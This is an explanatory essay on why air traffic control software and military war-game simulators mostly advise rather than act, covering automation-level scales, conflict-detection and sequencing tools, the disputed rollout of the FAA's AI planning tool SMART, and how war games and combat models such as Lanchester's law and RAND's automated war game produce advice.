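# Why air traffic control software and military war-game simulators advise people and do not act

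## What it means for a system to advise and not act

Air traffic control software predicts where aircraft will go and warns controllers when two of them will come too close. Military simulation software calculates how a battle might turn out. Most software of both kinds is advisory-only, which means it may inform, warn or recommend but cannot carry out its recommendations. A controller or commander decides and gives the order. This is a strong custom, with some important exceptions.

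In an invented example, two airliners are cruising at 35,000 feet on crossing routes. Air traffic control software projects that in eight minutes they will pass three nautical miles apart, where the rules require five, and marks the pair on a controller's screen. The controller checks that the altitude above is free and radios one crew to climb to 37,000 feet. The pilot repeats the instruction and climbs. If the controller had said nothing, the software would have kept the pair marked on the screen but would not have changed either aircraft's path.

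A commander's staff has written two plans for crossing a river. A staff officer runs each plan through a combat simulation a few hundred times. On average, the force loses fewer vehicles at the northern crossing but finishes the southern one half a day sooner. The commander reads the summary, asks what assumptions about the bridges the simulation uses, picks the northern crossing and signs an order, which the staff sends to the brigades. The simulation has no connection to the brigades, so its results would have had no effect in the field if the commander had ignored them.

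### Controllers and clearances

A controller looks after the aircraft in one block of airspace, or on one part of an airport, and talks to their pilots by radio. Tower controllers handle the runways, others handle the climb and descent around a busy airport, and controllers at regional centres handle the cruise in between. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) runs air traffic control in the United States, and its *Pilot/Controller Glossary* (2026) defines a centre's area as the airspace in which it provides control and advisory service. When an aircraft crosses from one controller's airspace into another's, the first controller transfers it to the second in a handoff. Traffic managers work further ahead and manage flows of traffic more than single aircraft. They compare the number of flights heading for a runway or a stretch of airspace with the number it can handle, and plan restrictions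 accordingly.

A controller issues clearances to pilots. 123ATC's *Air Traffic Clearance*, a copy of an older FAA glossary entry, defines a clearance as an authorisation to proceed under specified traffic conditions, given to prevent collisions. A pilot may ask for a different clearance but may not deviate from the current one except in an emergency. Because a clearance binds the pilot in this way, issuing one counts as an action, while marking two aircraft on a screen does not.

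Separation is the minimum distance that controllers must keep between aircraft. In cruising flight under radar, it is typically five nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically, and controllers need to maintain only one of the two. A conflict is a predicted loss of separation. A conflict alert warns that the loss is about to happen.

### War games, simulations and planning tools

The terms war game, combat simulation and planning tool mean different things, though people often use them interchangeably. A war game is an exercise in which people or programs make decisions for opposing sides in an invented conflict. It can run on a paper map, without a computer. A combat simulation is a computer model that calculates the outcome of military actions, such as who detects whom, who hits what, and how long a column takes to reach a river. It can run alone, as in the headquarters above,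 or inside a war game, where it determines what happens after each side has moved. A planning tool helps a staff build or compare courses of action, which are candidate plans put to a commander for decision. It deals with operations that somebody may really carry out.

A war-game program that plays the enemy may choose and make its moves without asking anyone, so it is fully autonomous within the game. But the forces it moves exist only in the model. Whether a system acts depends on where its output goes, so a program can be very independent within a simulation and still be only advisory in the outside world.

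### Four stages and ten levels

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) provides the usual way to distinguish advising from acting. It divides a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and carrying out the choice. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree. In the airliner example, radar and software gather nearly all the information, the software makes the predictions, and the controller chooses what to do and carries it out.

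An older scale treats automation as a single ladder. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, were reviewing how people operate underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance, a setting in which a machine often has to manage for a while on its own. The ten levels that grew out of that work run as follows, paraphrased from the version in the National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998), the report of an expert panel convened by an American scientific advisory body:

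1. The computer offers no help, and the person does everything.
2. The computer offers a complete set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto, then goes ahead.
7. It goes ahead and always informs the person afterwards.
8. It informs the person only on request.
9. It informs the person only if it decides to.
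10. It decides and acts without regard to the person.

The ladder became very influential, and Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the level descriptions more seriously than expected. Its weakness is that it mixes choosing an action with carrying it out. Levels 1 to 4 describe how far the computer narrows the choice, while from level 5 upwards the computer also carries the choice out. The National Research Council panel therefore used the ladder only for the choosing stage and added separate scales for the stages before and after it.

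One of those scales covers information. A system ranks higher on it the more it filters data, sends them to the people who need them, converts them into a usable form (for example, turning two aircraft's positions and speeds into the time until they meet), attaches a confidence estimate, cross-checks its sensors and answers requests. The other scale covers carrying out an action and has only two levels, manual and automated.

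Here are two ordinary tools on both sets of scales. The aviation tool is the conflict detection in the En Route Decision Support Tool, which the FAA defines as comparing trajectories to predict conflicts. The military tool is a combat simulation like the one in the headquarters. The placements are an interpretation of how such tools work, not official ratings.

| | Conflict detection for controllers | Combat simulation run on a staff's plans |
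|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Mostly automated: flight and position data feed in | Mostly manual: staff enter forces, terrain and plans |
| Analysing it | Automated: software compares trajectories | Automated: software calculates losses and timings |
| Choosing | Controller | Commander |
| Carrying out | Controller speaks the clearance | Commander signs, staff send the order |
| Place on the ten-level ladder | 1 | 1, or 4 if the software also names a preferred plan |

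The ladder rates only how far the choice of action is automated, and prediction belongs to the analysing stage. A tool that finds a conflict without proposing a way out of it therefore scores 1, even though it does work no controller could do by eye. For the same reason, "low automation" is a poor description of advisory-only systems, since their analysis may be fully automated.

One argument for dividing the work this way is that prediction software makes up for controllers' weaknesses while still using their strengths. The National Research Council panel found that controllers are weak at watching for rare events and at projecting several flight paths through space and time, but strong at solving problems that require creativity or knowledge from a distant field.

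Military researchers have adopted the same vocabulary. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan list choosing appropriate levels of automation as one of ten challenges for people who supervise systems in network-centric warfare, which is based on the idea that forces fight better when linked by shared information.

### The 1998 rule

The National Research Council panel favoured high levels of automation in choosing what to do when a task involves relatively little uncertainty and risk. For tasks with greater uncertainty and risk, the panel said automation "should not proceed beyond the level of suggesting a preferred decision/action alternative", which is level 4 on the ladder.

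When software decides to hand an aircraft over to the next controller, the consequences are easy to predict and the risk is fairly low. But the National Research Council panel counted sending clearances to aircraft among the uncertain and risky tasks, because the pilot may be unable to comply with a clearance or may follow it wrongly.

The panel allowed designs to go above this ceiling if they meet demanding conditions. The design must prevent the loss of vigilance, situation awareness, operating skill, and teamwork and communication. It must also make it possible to counteract complacency, recover from failure, and resolve the conflict if aircraft lose separation.

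A companion recommendation covers how decisions are carried out, and its wording is softer. The National Research Council panel "advised" that a person implement the decision by hand or by voice when software has narrowed the options to a few, especially when it offers a single preferred one. The panel's stated reason is that this will "encourage the operator to review the contents of the recommended decision". For example, a controller who has to say "climb to flight level three seven zero" must at least read the number first.

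This second recommendation closes a gap that the ceiling leaves open. A controller can accept a level 4 suggestion by speaking the clearance or by sending it with one keypress over data link, a digital text channel to the cockpit. The software has only made a suggestion either way, but the keypress makes the system hard to distinguish from level 5, where the computer carries out whatever the person approves. The panel classes the single keypress as automated implementation in its opening chapter, but its recommendation defines "manual" as "operator initiated", which surely includes a keypress. The stricter reading, which treats the keypress as automated, fits the stated reason better, since a controller can press a key without reading what it sends.

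The National Research Council panel asked for a similar check in the cockpit. It said that messages bearing directly on control of the aircraft should enter the flight management system, the computer that steers an airliner along its route, only when the pilot actively chooses to load them.

The rule closely matched existing practice. The National Research Council panel reviewed the tasks of American controllers and found that highly automated features, those that virtually replace the controller's action, were largely confined to mentally simpler work such as sensing and displaying aircraft positions. Software assisted with planning and resolving conflicts, but controllers performed these tasks and were responsible for them. The panel listed no automation in service or in development for instructing pilots in cruising flight on heading, speed and altitude, though it listed data link as a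 future concept.

### No means of acting, approval and veto

People use the phrase "a human makes the decision" for three different designs. An advisory-only system cannot act, so the person must speak the clearance or write the order. In an approval system, the machine prepares the action and carries it out when the person agrees (level 5). In a veto system, the machine acts after a time limit unless the person stops it (level 6).

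One practical test is whether the action goes ahead if the person has fainted. It does with a veto system, but not with an advisory-only or approval system. A second test separates those last two by how little the person can do and still cause the action. In an approval system, this may be a single click, made by reflex because the system has been right every time that month. An advisory-only system requires more effort, although a bored controller can still read a suggestion aloud without thinking about it.

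Approval and veto are the two designs that sound most alike, but they differ in what happens when a commander doesn't read the system's message. An action that needs approval is blocked, while one that is only subject to veto goes ahead.

Research software built to advise can later be extended to act. The German Aerospace Center (DLR) built a tool called TraMICS for controllers who direct aircraft on the ground at airports. It calculates and proposes conflict-free taxi routes; the controller accepts or changes them and gives every command by radio. *Towards Full ATC Automation for Aircraft Ground movement*, by Nöhren, Schaper and Tyburzy, describes a successor, AutoTraMICS, that selects a solution and sends the commands itself. In the mode meant for trials, the controller still handles runway crossings and any conflict the software cannot solve. The software announces commands before sending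 them, which gives the controller a chance to step in and puts the design near the veto end. The controller can also switch the system back to proposing only. The software plans routes either way, but in the automated modes it also performs the last two of the four stages, choosing the solution and carrying it out.

AutoTraMICS runs only in a simulator, on a slightly altered copy of Hamburg Airport. The researchers chose ground traffic because an aircraft on a taxiway can stop when something goes wrong, and they do not expect full automation to be feasible in real operations for some years. On a European scale from 0 to 5, they classify TraMICS as level 2 and AutoTraMICS as level 4 or 5, depending on the mode. These levels are not directly comparable with those on the 1978 ladder, where a level 4 system suggests actions instead of taking them.

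### How general the custom is

IFATCA, the international federation of controllers' associations, reported in April 2024 that air traffic automation served "only as a supporting tool for information and suggestions" to controllers. Its paper, *Review of Automation Policies*, also cites a policy that systems using artificial intelligence or machine learning should only support the controller's decision and not replace it. The federation represents the people whose jobs are at stake, so its policy is better evidence of what controllers want than of what is safe. Its factual claim agrees with what the panel had found a quarter of a century earlier, but it is a little too sweeping. The paper itself credits automatic data exchange between control units with sparing controllers a spoken estimate for every flight. In that exchange the software does act, though the task is low in risk, as the 1998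 rule would allow. IFATCA also notes many projects under way on clearances that software would generate itself.

Limiting war-game simulators to advice needs less justification, because their output is about forces that exist only in a model. The limit becomes a real design decision when a planning tool shares a network with the units that would carry out the plan.

Software in both fields usually only advises, but both have exceptions. When an airliner's collision avoidance system issues a command to climb or descend, the pilots must obey it, and some air-defence weapons can fire without a human ordering each shot.

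## How air traffic control software produces advice

Before a warning appears on a controller's screen, the software collects data on two aircraft, predicts their paths and checks whether those paths come too close. Some tools then propose a solution. Each step relies on the one before it, so an early error can lead to a wrong result that looks just like a correct one on the screen.

### Collecting the data

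Radar gives the software each aircraft's position, roughly every five seconds near a busy airport and every twelve in cruising flight. A transponder, a radio device on board, adds the aircraft's identity and altitude. The software compares successive positions to calculate speed and direction. The flight plan adds details that radar can't measure, such as the route ahead, the intended altitude and the aircraft type.

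Radar data and flight plans can both lag behind events. The software calculates an aircraft's direction from its past positions, so it needs a few radar sweeps to register a turn. If a controller tells a pilot to turn left around a storm and doesn't type the change into the computer, the flight plan is out of date and the software predicts the wrong path.

### Predicting the path

The simplest method projects an aircraft's path in a straight line from its current speed and direction. American conflict alerts worked this way when the National Research Council panel reviewed them in 1998. The method doesn't use the flight plan, so an outdated plan can't cause errors, but it misses any turn or level-off the crew is about to make. Suppose one aircraft is climbing to 34,000 feet and another is cruising above it at 35,000. The projected path takes the climbing aircraft through 35,000 feet, so the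 software may warn of a conflict even though that aircraft will level off below the other.

More elaborate tools calculate a trajectory, which is the aircraft's expected position and altitude at each moment of the flight ahead. They combine the flight plan with forecast winds and a model of how that type of aircraft climbs, cruises and descends. A trajectory can follow a bend in the route, but it depends on more inputs, any of which may be wrong. The wind may not match the forecast. A fully loaded airliner climbs more slowly than a half-empty one of the same type, and the software may not have the weight. When the National Research Council panel described the User Request Evaluation Tool (URET), which the MITRE Corporation developed for American controllers, the tool also did not account for changes that the aircraft's own flight management system was scheduled to make.

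### Testing one pair of aircraft

In this example, aircraft A is 40 nautical miles west of a crossing point and flying east. Aircraft B is 37 miles south of the same point and flying north. Both are level at the same altitude and flying at 480 knots, or 8 miles a minute.

After *t* minutes, A is 40 − 8*t* miles short of the crossing point and B is 37 − 8*t* miles short. Their paths meet at a right angle, so Pythagoras gives the distance between them:

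distance = √((40 − 8*t*)² + (37 − 8*t*)²)

This distance is smallest when B is as far past the crossing point as A is short of it, so 40 − 8*t* = 8*t* − 37. Solving for *t* gives 77 ÷ 16, or about 4.8 minutes. At that moment A is 1.5 miles short of the crossing and B is 1.5 miles beyond it, so they are about 2.1 miles apart. The standard is 5 miles, so the pair fails the horizontal test. By the same formula, the distance drops below 5 miles after about 4.4 minutes and stays there for about 48 seconds.

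The software also checks altitude, since 1,000 feet of vertical separation would be enough on its own. It then repeats these checks for other pairs of aircraft. A hundred aircraft make 4,950 pairs, but the software can quickly discard any pair whose aircraft are hundreds of miles apart.

Computers do this arithmetic reliably, but choosing how much margin to add for errors in the inputs is harder. With no margin, the software gives no warning about a pair of aircraft predicted to pass 5.5 miles apart, even if the prediction could easily be off by a mile. A wide margin produces a warning for that pair, but also for many others that would have passed safely. These false alarms affect how controllers treat the next warning.

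### Why looking further ahead is harder

Suppose the software has A's speed wrong by 15 knots because the wind has changed. The error in A's predicted position then grows by a quarter of a mile a minute. It reaches 1.2 miles after 4.8 minutes and 5 miles, the whole separation standard, after 20 minutes.

The table shows how this affects the conflict test. In the right-hand column, both aircraft fly the same courses but start further back, so that their closest approach is 20 minutes away if both fly at 480 knots. B always flies at 480 knots.

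| A's actual speed | Closest distance, starting 4.8 minutes out | Closest distance, starting 20 minutes out |
|---|---|---|
| 480 knots, as predicted | 2.1 miles | 2.1 miles |
| 465 knots | 3.0 miles | 5.7 miles |
| 495 knots | 1.3 miles | 1.4 miles |

If the two aircraft start 4.8 minutes out, they are in conflict whichever speed is correct, but from 20 minutes out a small speed error determines whether they conflict or cross legally. A controller who acts on the 20-minute prediction may therefore move an aircraft unnecessarily.

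In the same example, a controller who acts 20 minutes ahead can solve the problem just by asking A to slow down by 15 knots. At 4.8 minutes, A would have to slow by nearly 50 knots. Jets in cruising flight have little room to change speed, so the controller would probably have to turn or climb one of the two aircraft instead. Early advice is less certain but allows gentler corrections, which is a large part of why controllers have separate tools for different time horizons.

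### Conflict alert

The short-term conflict alert predicts conflicts no more than a few minutes ahead. On the radar screen, a small block of text called a data tag appears next to each aircraft's symbol and shows the aircraft's identity, altitude and speed. When the alert triggers, the tags of the two aircraft typically flash or change colour, and some systems also sound a tone.

The alert identifies the two aircraft but doesn't include a way to keep them apart. The controller has very little time to check whether the danger is real, choose a turn or a change of altitude, and radio the instruction to the pilot. In the example above, if the alert came two minutes before the loss of separation, the controller would have to notice it, understand it and speak within those two minutes, leaving enough time for the pilot to reply and turn.

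Because the alert is based on an aircraft's current motion, it can catch mistakes that would not appear in a flight plan, such as a pilot's turn onto the wrong heading, which shows up in the radar data within a few sweeps. For the same reason, it also gives false warnings about aircraft that are about to level off.

### Conflict probes and proposed solutions

A conflict probe searches further ahead. One such probe, URET, looked 20 minutes into the future. Two controllers often share a block of airspace. The radar controller talks to pilots, while a planning controller beside them uses a tool like URET to look for problems further out.

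Its screen showed projected flight paths on a map, with a list of flights alongside. Red marked a likely conflict and amber a possible one. According to the National Research Council panel, amber covered a wider band of uncertainty about what the aircraft would do. This is a fairly honest way to handle the 20-minute problem, since the planner can see that some warnings are much weaker than others.

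URET also left people to choose the solution. The planner could try one out, such as having one aircraft fly 30 knots faster, and the software would redraw the paths and test them again. If the result looked good, the planner suggested the change to the radar controller, who could then instruct the pilot. The display clearly marked these paths as trials so that a controller wouldn't see a conflict-free path and assume the aircraft had already been told to fly it.

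MITRE tested URET at the Indianapolis control centre with four teams of three controllers, after 16 hours of training. The teams gave aircraft fewer instructions to manoeuvre, and all aircraft stayed at least the required distance apart. According to the National Research Council panel, controllers working without URET tend to be cautious and move aircraft that might come too close, whereas URET often showed that the aircraft would pass safely. Controllers could also tell more quickly whether a pilot's request for a different route was free of conflicts. These results are encouraging, but the trial was small, and some of the benefit may have come from having an extra person, because a third controller in each team operated URET and advised the other two.

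A probe can test only for the hazards its designers included, so a path it finds clear of other aircraft may still lead into a thunderstorm. The National Research Council panel worried that planning tools might not account for hazards that controllers normally consider, such as weather.

Britain's iFACTS is a similar tool. NATS, the company that controls most British airspace, uses it at its Swanwick centre to predict aircraft paths and show controllers which pairs of aircraft may come too close to each other.

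Other tools propose solutions. The Descent Advisor, which NASA developed for controllers handling aircraft descending to an airport, included a probe that checked for conflicts up to 20 minutes ahead. When it found one, it first suggested a change of speed or altitude, and it suggested a turn only if neither would work. That puts the tool at level 4 on the ladder. The controller could accept or ignore the suggestion, and still had to give the clearance by voice.

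The Highly Interactive Problem Solver, a European research tool from the air traffic organisation Eurocontrol, was an approval system rather than an advisory one. It drew conflicts as coloured shapes on the screen, and a controller used a mouse to drag an aircraft's planned path clear of them. Accepting the result triggered the clearance. In British trials in late 1995, 32 controllers from eight organisations were very enthusiastic about it, but the wider set of tools in the trial got mixed reviews. The wider set seemed to spread work more evenly between the two controllers but raised the total workload, and it didn't produce the improvement in situation awareness that the researchers had expected.

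### Sequencing advice

Aircraft arrive at a busy airport from several directions and have to form a line for each runway, with gaps that are safe but no longer than necessary. Sequencing tools predict when each aircraft would arrive and work out an order and a timetable.

The Center TRACON Automation System (CTAS) came out of research by NASA and the FAA. TRACON is the American name for the radar facility that handles traffic around a busy airport. CTAS has three parts, which advise different people as an aircraft gets closer to the airport.

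The Traffic Management Advisor gives each aircraft a place in the arrival sequence and a scheduled arrival time, starting about 200 miles or 45 minutes before the final approach. A traffic manager sees a timeline comparing scheduled with estimated arrivals, a list of other ways to use the runways, and a graph of expected traffic in 15-minute blocks. The manager can compare several plans before choosing one. NASA's *Multi-Center Traffic Management Advisor* describes the tool as decision support, and the FAA later deployed it at its control centres.

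The Descent Advisor turns the timetable into advice for individual aircraft, such as where to begin the descent and how fast to fly. The advice appears as an extra line in the aircraft's data tag, and markers on the radar screen show where to give the instruction.

The Final Approach Spacing Tool covers the last stretch before landing and comes in two versions. The passive version shows only the aircraft's runway and its place in the landing sequence, so the controller has to work out the turns and speeds that will get it there. The active version also suggests the speeds and headings. In both versions, the advice has no effect on the aircraft until the controller speaks to the pilot.

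COMPAS, a German system that went into service at Frankfurt in 1991, gives much looser advice. It shows arrivals on a timeline and puts one of four letters next to each aircraft:

- X means speed it up, by up to two minutes.
- O means leave it alone.
- R means delay it, by up to four minutes.
- H means hold it for more than four minutes.

A controller who sees an R has to decide how to delay the aircraft, for example by slowing it down or sending it on a longer path. The National Research Council panel contrasts this with the Descent Advisor, which might propose a specific instruction such as descending to 7,000 feet. Vague advice gives the controller more work but makes it harder to pass on a bad instruction without thinking.

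Predicted arrival times can be wrong for all the same reasons as conflict predictions. A crew may also abandon a landing, or a runway may close without warning, and force a change of plan. The Final Approach Spacing Tool can quickly recalculate the sequence at these times, which are also when controllers are busiest.

In field tests during the 1990s, CTAS improved traffic flow by 13 percent, according to a National Research Council panel, and a six-month study at Dallas found no overall increase in communications. In training, controllers first ran the software alongside real traffic without using its advice, so they could compare its suggestions with their own decisions. The panel warned that if CTAS lets an airport pack arrivals more tightly, controllers have less room to recover when it gives bad advice or stops working.

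### SMART, the FAA's newest tool

Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories (SMART) uses AI to predict hours or days ahead where traffic will exceed what airports and airspace can handle. It then recommends different routes and schedules. Its main users are traffic managers, not the controllers who talk to pilots.

The FAA began using SMART on 21 September 2026 at the three main airports around Washington. AVweb's *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* reported that the agency was extending it to all 22 of its en route centres on 10 November. The software draws on about 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths, traffic volume and controller staffing. Air Space Intelligence, a Boston company that already sold similar software to airlines, builds it under a 12-year contract worth nearly $876 million. According to MeriTalk's *House Democrats Seek GAO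 Audit of FAA's AI-Based Air Traffic Tools*, the contract also pays for a new traffic flow system that SMART runs inside.

To show Congress what he wants from SMART, FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford described 19 flights to Reagan National Airport that had to divert because a storm moved faster than the FAA's weather picture showed. He said SMART's forecasts could have helped planners find routes around the storm, according to MeriTalk's *FAA Chief Says SMART Tool Is Still in Validation*.

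A recommendation passes through several people before it affects a flight. FAA specialists in Washington review the output and send suggestions to the agency's command center in Virginia, which forwards them to individual facilities. Local managers there decide whether to use them, although The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Atlanta one of first to see new AI air traffic control tool* (2026) reports that controllers make that decision. The airline then gets the proposed route and can also turn it down, according to the same article. If nobody accepts the new plan, the flight keeps its existing one.

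SMART has no role in separating aircraft. The FAA's pre-launch fact sheet, *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, calls it a "planning layer" and says controllers handle separation. The sheet also says SMART identifies "potential conflicts", which seems to mean clashes between plans, such as too many flights due at one airport, rather than two aircraft about to come within five miles of each other.

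### The dispute over SMART

On the day SMART launched, Don Beyer, a Democratic congressman whose Virginia district includes Reagan National, called for the FAA to suspend it until feedback from controllers and independent stress tests showed that it was safe. In his office's statement, *Beyer Calls For Suspension Of AI System Deployed By FAA* (2026), he called the system "unproven". He said he had learned that the FAA had neither consulted controllers on the design nor trained them before the launch, and that SMART could adjust schedules and perhaps even routes.

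The FAA replied that SMART can't replace controllers or take over an aircraft, and that its staff review every recommendation, according to MeriTalk's *FAA Rolls Out AI-Enabled Air Traffic Control Tool at DC Airports*. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy called Beyer's objection "complete stupidity" and said the software predicts weather so that people can make better decisions, as Common Dreams' *'FAA Should Not Use My Constituents as Guinea Pigs'* reported. Phillip Buckendorf, who runs Air Space Intelligence, said in KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* that "the machine never makes a decision" and invited critics to look at the technology.

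The National Air Traffic Controllers Association, the controllers' union, said it had no part in designing, testing or introducing SMART and so couldn't comment on its effect on controllers, according to Texas Public Radio's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026).

The replies deal well with the fear that software is now directing aircraft, but they contain little about training or testing, the stronger part of Beyer's case. The union's statement supports his claim that the FAA left controllers out. A tool that only advises can still cause trouble if people accept bad advice. For example, several reroutes that each look sensible could send too many flights through one controller's airspace at once.

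Graham (2026) reported on 2 October, in *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool*, that a conversation with Bedford had eased some of Beyer's worries. But a week later, Beyer helped lead a letter asking the FAA to pause SMART. In the letter (Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez, 2026), the lawmakers wrote that they had seen no safety evaluations and that some frontline workers had heard about the launch only days beforehand, or not at all.

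The FAA went ahead with the national expansion 50 days into a planned 90-day validation period. Bedford told a House subcommittee on 1 December that the agency was still validating SMART with airlines, and that others in the industry had asked to try it outside the capital region. He said the software runs separately from the systems in towers and control centres. Representative Hank Johnson asked which benchmarks would show that it was ready to expand. Bedford mentioned a safety officer working on the project but named no specific benchmarks, according to MeriTalk.

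Three days after the expansion, a telecommunications failure stopped flights across the country. The timing led people to suspect SMART, but the FAA ruled it out, noting that it doesn't feed information directly into the air traffic control system, according to AVweb's *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout*. In Texas Public Radio's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026), Bedford traced the failure to a contractor who forced through a change to network equipment while the main fibre line had a fault.

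### First results from SMART

By 10 November, the FAA said SMART had helped reroute 180 flights, saving each an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel. That is fewer than four flights a day and about 30 hours of flying time, which is tiny for a national system. The count later passed 200. Delta Air Lines said 29 of its flights took SMART reroutes around weather in Atlanta on 4 November, the Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported. Delta also said FAA facilities in the area had accepted 50 of 58 recommendations.

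The people reviewing the advice accepted 86 percent of it, but they weren't necessarily right to. The average savings are also hard to interpret because they cover only the flights that changed route. They leave out delays to other aircraft, which can occur when a shortcut puts one flight ahead of others in a queue.

Even the time saved on a single flight can be hard to verify. The Dallas Morning News' *New FAA Artificial-Intelligence Software Is Helping Cut Flight Delays at DFW Airport* describes a cargo flight from Tampa to Dallas that, according to the Transportation Department, took a shorter route and arrived 12 minutes early. Scripps News' *FAA turns to AI to cut delays and shorten flights nationwide* reports a Tampa–Dallas flight that saved 42 minutes. These could be different flights, or the same flight measured against a delay it would otherwise have had. Outsiders can't easily check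 because the department didn't give the Dallas newspaper the date or the operator's name.

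## How war-game simulators produce advice

War-game software usually produces a finding about one plan or a comparison of several. Staff officers discuss that result and revise their plans before a commander orders anything, whereas an air traffic controller may act on a conflict warning within a minute or two.

### One cycle of a war game

A game begins with a scenario, which describes the conflict and each side's forces and goals. In an invented example, Blue (the usual name for the planners' own side) must get six supply ships to an island, and Red must stop them. The designers list both sides' ships, aircraft and missiles and decide what each side knows about the other.

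The two teams then write orders in separate rooms. Blue sends the convoy along the southern route with two escorts. Red guesses wrong, putting three submarines across the northern route and one across the southern.

The next step, which war-gamers call adjudication, is to work out what happens. An experienced officer can judge the outcome, the game's staff can roll dice and look up a table, or a combat simulation can calculate it. In this example, the single submarine finds the convoy and sinks two supply ships. The staff update the map and tell each team only what it would know in a real war. Both teams then write new orders, and the cycle repeats.

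The US Naval War College traditionally runs its games in much this way. Adjudicators play the subordinate commanders on both sides and carry out the players' orders (Compton, Sampson and Mroszczyk, 2026, *Rethinking Wargame Design and Analysis in the Modern Age*). Experts then decide the results of any fighting, usually overnight.

Analysts record the orders, the players' reasons and the results. After the last turn, they look for the decisions that affected the outcome. In the convoy game, they might report that the ships got through only when Blue had patrol aircraft overhead, and recommend basing more aircraft nearby. Some people must then find the money, the airfield and the crews, and others must approve the plan.

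### Where the results go

Some games are research. The Naval War College describes war gaming as one of the "pillars" of the Navy's analysis, alongside intelligence, exercises, testing, computer modelling and others. Together they inform decisions about what forces to build and how to use them. The finding about patrol aircraft would therefore be one piece of evidence among several, some of which might contradict it.

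Other games test a plan that a headquarters is working on. Under American planning doctrine, the staff plays a course of action through rounds of action, reaction and counteraction to expose its weaknesses, according to the summary in Small Wars Journal's *AI-Enabled Wargaming at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College*. The staff can then fix the plan and compare it with the alternatives. The commander picks one, and the staff turns it into an order.

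Real headquarters often fall short of this. Appleget, Kline and Burks write that staffs at combatant commands, the American military's top-level commands, lack the time and skill to war-game each commander's plan more than once, if at all. The game tests the commander's preferred course of action against the enemy's most likely one. This may improve the preferred course, but it doesn't compare the commander's options or show what happens if the enemy does something less likely.

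People also misread the results. *The Use and Abuse of War Games* (CDR Salamander, 2026) quotes a passage from the Naval War College Review in which Charles Edward Gehrke argues that people have kept judging war games as forecasts, a standard that games can't meet. This seems right for a game played once. If the convoy gets through, that shows one way it could happen, but a different Red team might have guessed the southern route.

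### A small combat model

When software adjudicates, its results depend strongly on the numbers people enter, as in Lanchester's square law, one of the oldest combat models. Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer, published it during the First World War. The law assumes that every unit can fire at any enemy unit and switches to a new target as soon as it destroys the old one.

Suppose 100 tanks fight 80, and each tank destroys one enemy tank every ten hours on average. In the first hour, the larger side destroys ten tanks and loses eight, which leaves 92 against 70. In the second hour, it destroys about nine and loses seven, which leaves 85 against 61. The smaller side does less damage as it shrinks, so the gap keeps widening.

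To find the end of the fight, let *L* be the number of tanks on the larger side, *S* the number on the smaller side, and *e* how many times as effective each of the smaller side's tanks is. If a tank on the larger side destroys *k* enemy tanks per hour, then in a very short time *t* the larger side loses *ekSt* tanks and the smaller side loses *kLt*. So *L*² falls by about 2*L* × *ekSt*, and *eS*² falls by about 2*eS* × *kLt*. These are the same amount, which means that the difference between the two stays constant throughout the battle:

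*L*² − *eS*² = constant

If the two sides' tanks are equally effective, *e* is 1 and the constant is 100² − 80² = 3,600. When the smaller side has no tanks left, *L*² equals 3,600, so 60 of the larger side's tanks survive. The larger side starts with 25 percent more tanks and loses 40 of them while destroying all 80 enemy tanks.

The next table changes only the effectiveness of the smaller side's tanks.

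| Effectiveness of each tank on the smaller side | Winner | Winner's surviving tanks |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Larger side | 60 |
| 1.2 | Larger side | 48 |
| 1.4 | Larger side | 32 |
| 1.5 | Larger side | 20 |
| 1.6 | Smaller side | 12 |

The result flips at about 1.56, which is 100² divided by 80². A staff officer who enters 1.5 would tell the commander of the 100 tanks that an attack will succeed with heavy losses, while one who enters 1.6 would say that it will fail. The two inputs differ by less than 7 percent, and probably no one could estimate the relative quality of two armies that precisely before they fight.

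Many simulations add chance, so that a shot sometimes misses and each run ends differently. Analysts then run the model hundreds of times and average the results. Averaging reduces the effect of luck but doesn't correct a wrong estimate, since every run uses the same one. It is more useful to try a range of values and tell the commander where the answer changes. If analysts report that the attack works unless the enemy's tanks are more than about one and a half times as good as ours, the commander knows what to ask the intelligence officers. Neither method tests whether the formula resembles a real battle.

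### RAND's automated war game

In Lanchester's model, both sides fight until one has nothing left, and nobody makes a decision. A real commander losing that badly might retreat, call for help or escalate. Human war-game players consider these options, but their games have other weaknesses.

In 1978 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, complained that analysts of nuclear strategy had to choose between human war games and computer models. Shukiar (1985) explains the problem in *Automated War Gaming*. Human teams worry about politics and how the enemy will respond, so their games are realistic, but a second team may play the same scenario quite differently. Analysts can't rerun a game with the same players to see where another choice would have led, because the players already know how it turned out. A computer model could be run again with one number changed, but it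 included little about how people behave.

The Strategy Assessment Center at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, replaced the human teams in war games with programs that followed written rules. The Blue program represented the United States, the Red program represented the Soviet Union and a third represented other countries. A separate combat simulation moved the forces and calculated the fighting. RAND had a prototype by 1985, after two years of intensive work.

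The Red and Blue programs copied a chain of command. Blue's top set of rules stood in for the President and the National Security Council and chose the war plan. The next two levels coordinated the plan, first worldwide and then across Europe. The level below them ran the campaign in each theatre, such as central Europe, and gave most of the military orders. Another set of rules handled the day-to-day fighting.

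Most of these programs were inactive most of the time. The simulation advanced the clock and checked a list of conditions at every tick. When a condition was met, the clock stopped and the relevant program ran. Some conditions were expected, such as reaching an objective, and started the next phase of the plan. Others meant that the plan's assumptions had failed. For example, if the enemy used nuclear weapons against a theatre that was following a conventional plan, the theatre program notified the level above, giving a reason and a recommendation from a fixed list. The higher level could adjust the plan, loosen its limits or replace it.

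Shukiar gives an example from a Soviet deployment in Europe. The theatre program ordered the deployment and waited. If the deployment finished, the program moved on. If the time limit passed first, it requested an extension from the level above. If one of the plan's limits was broken, it reported the breach instead.

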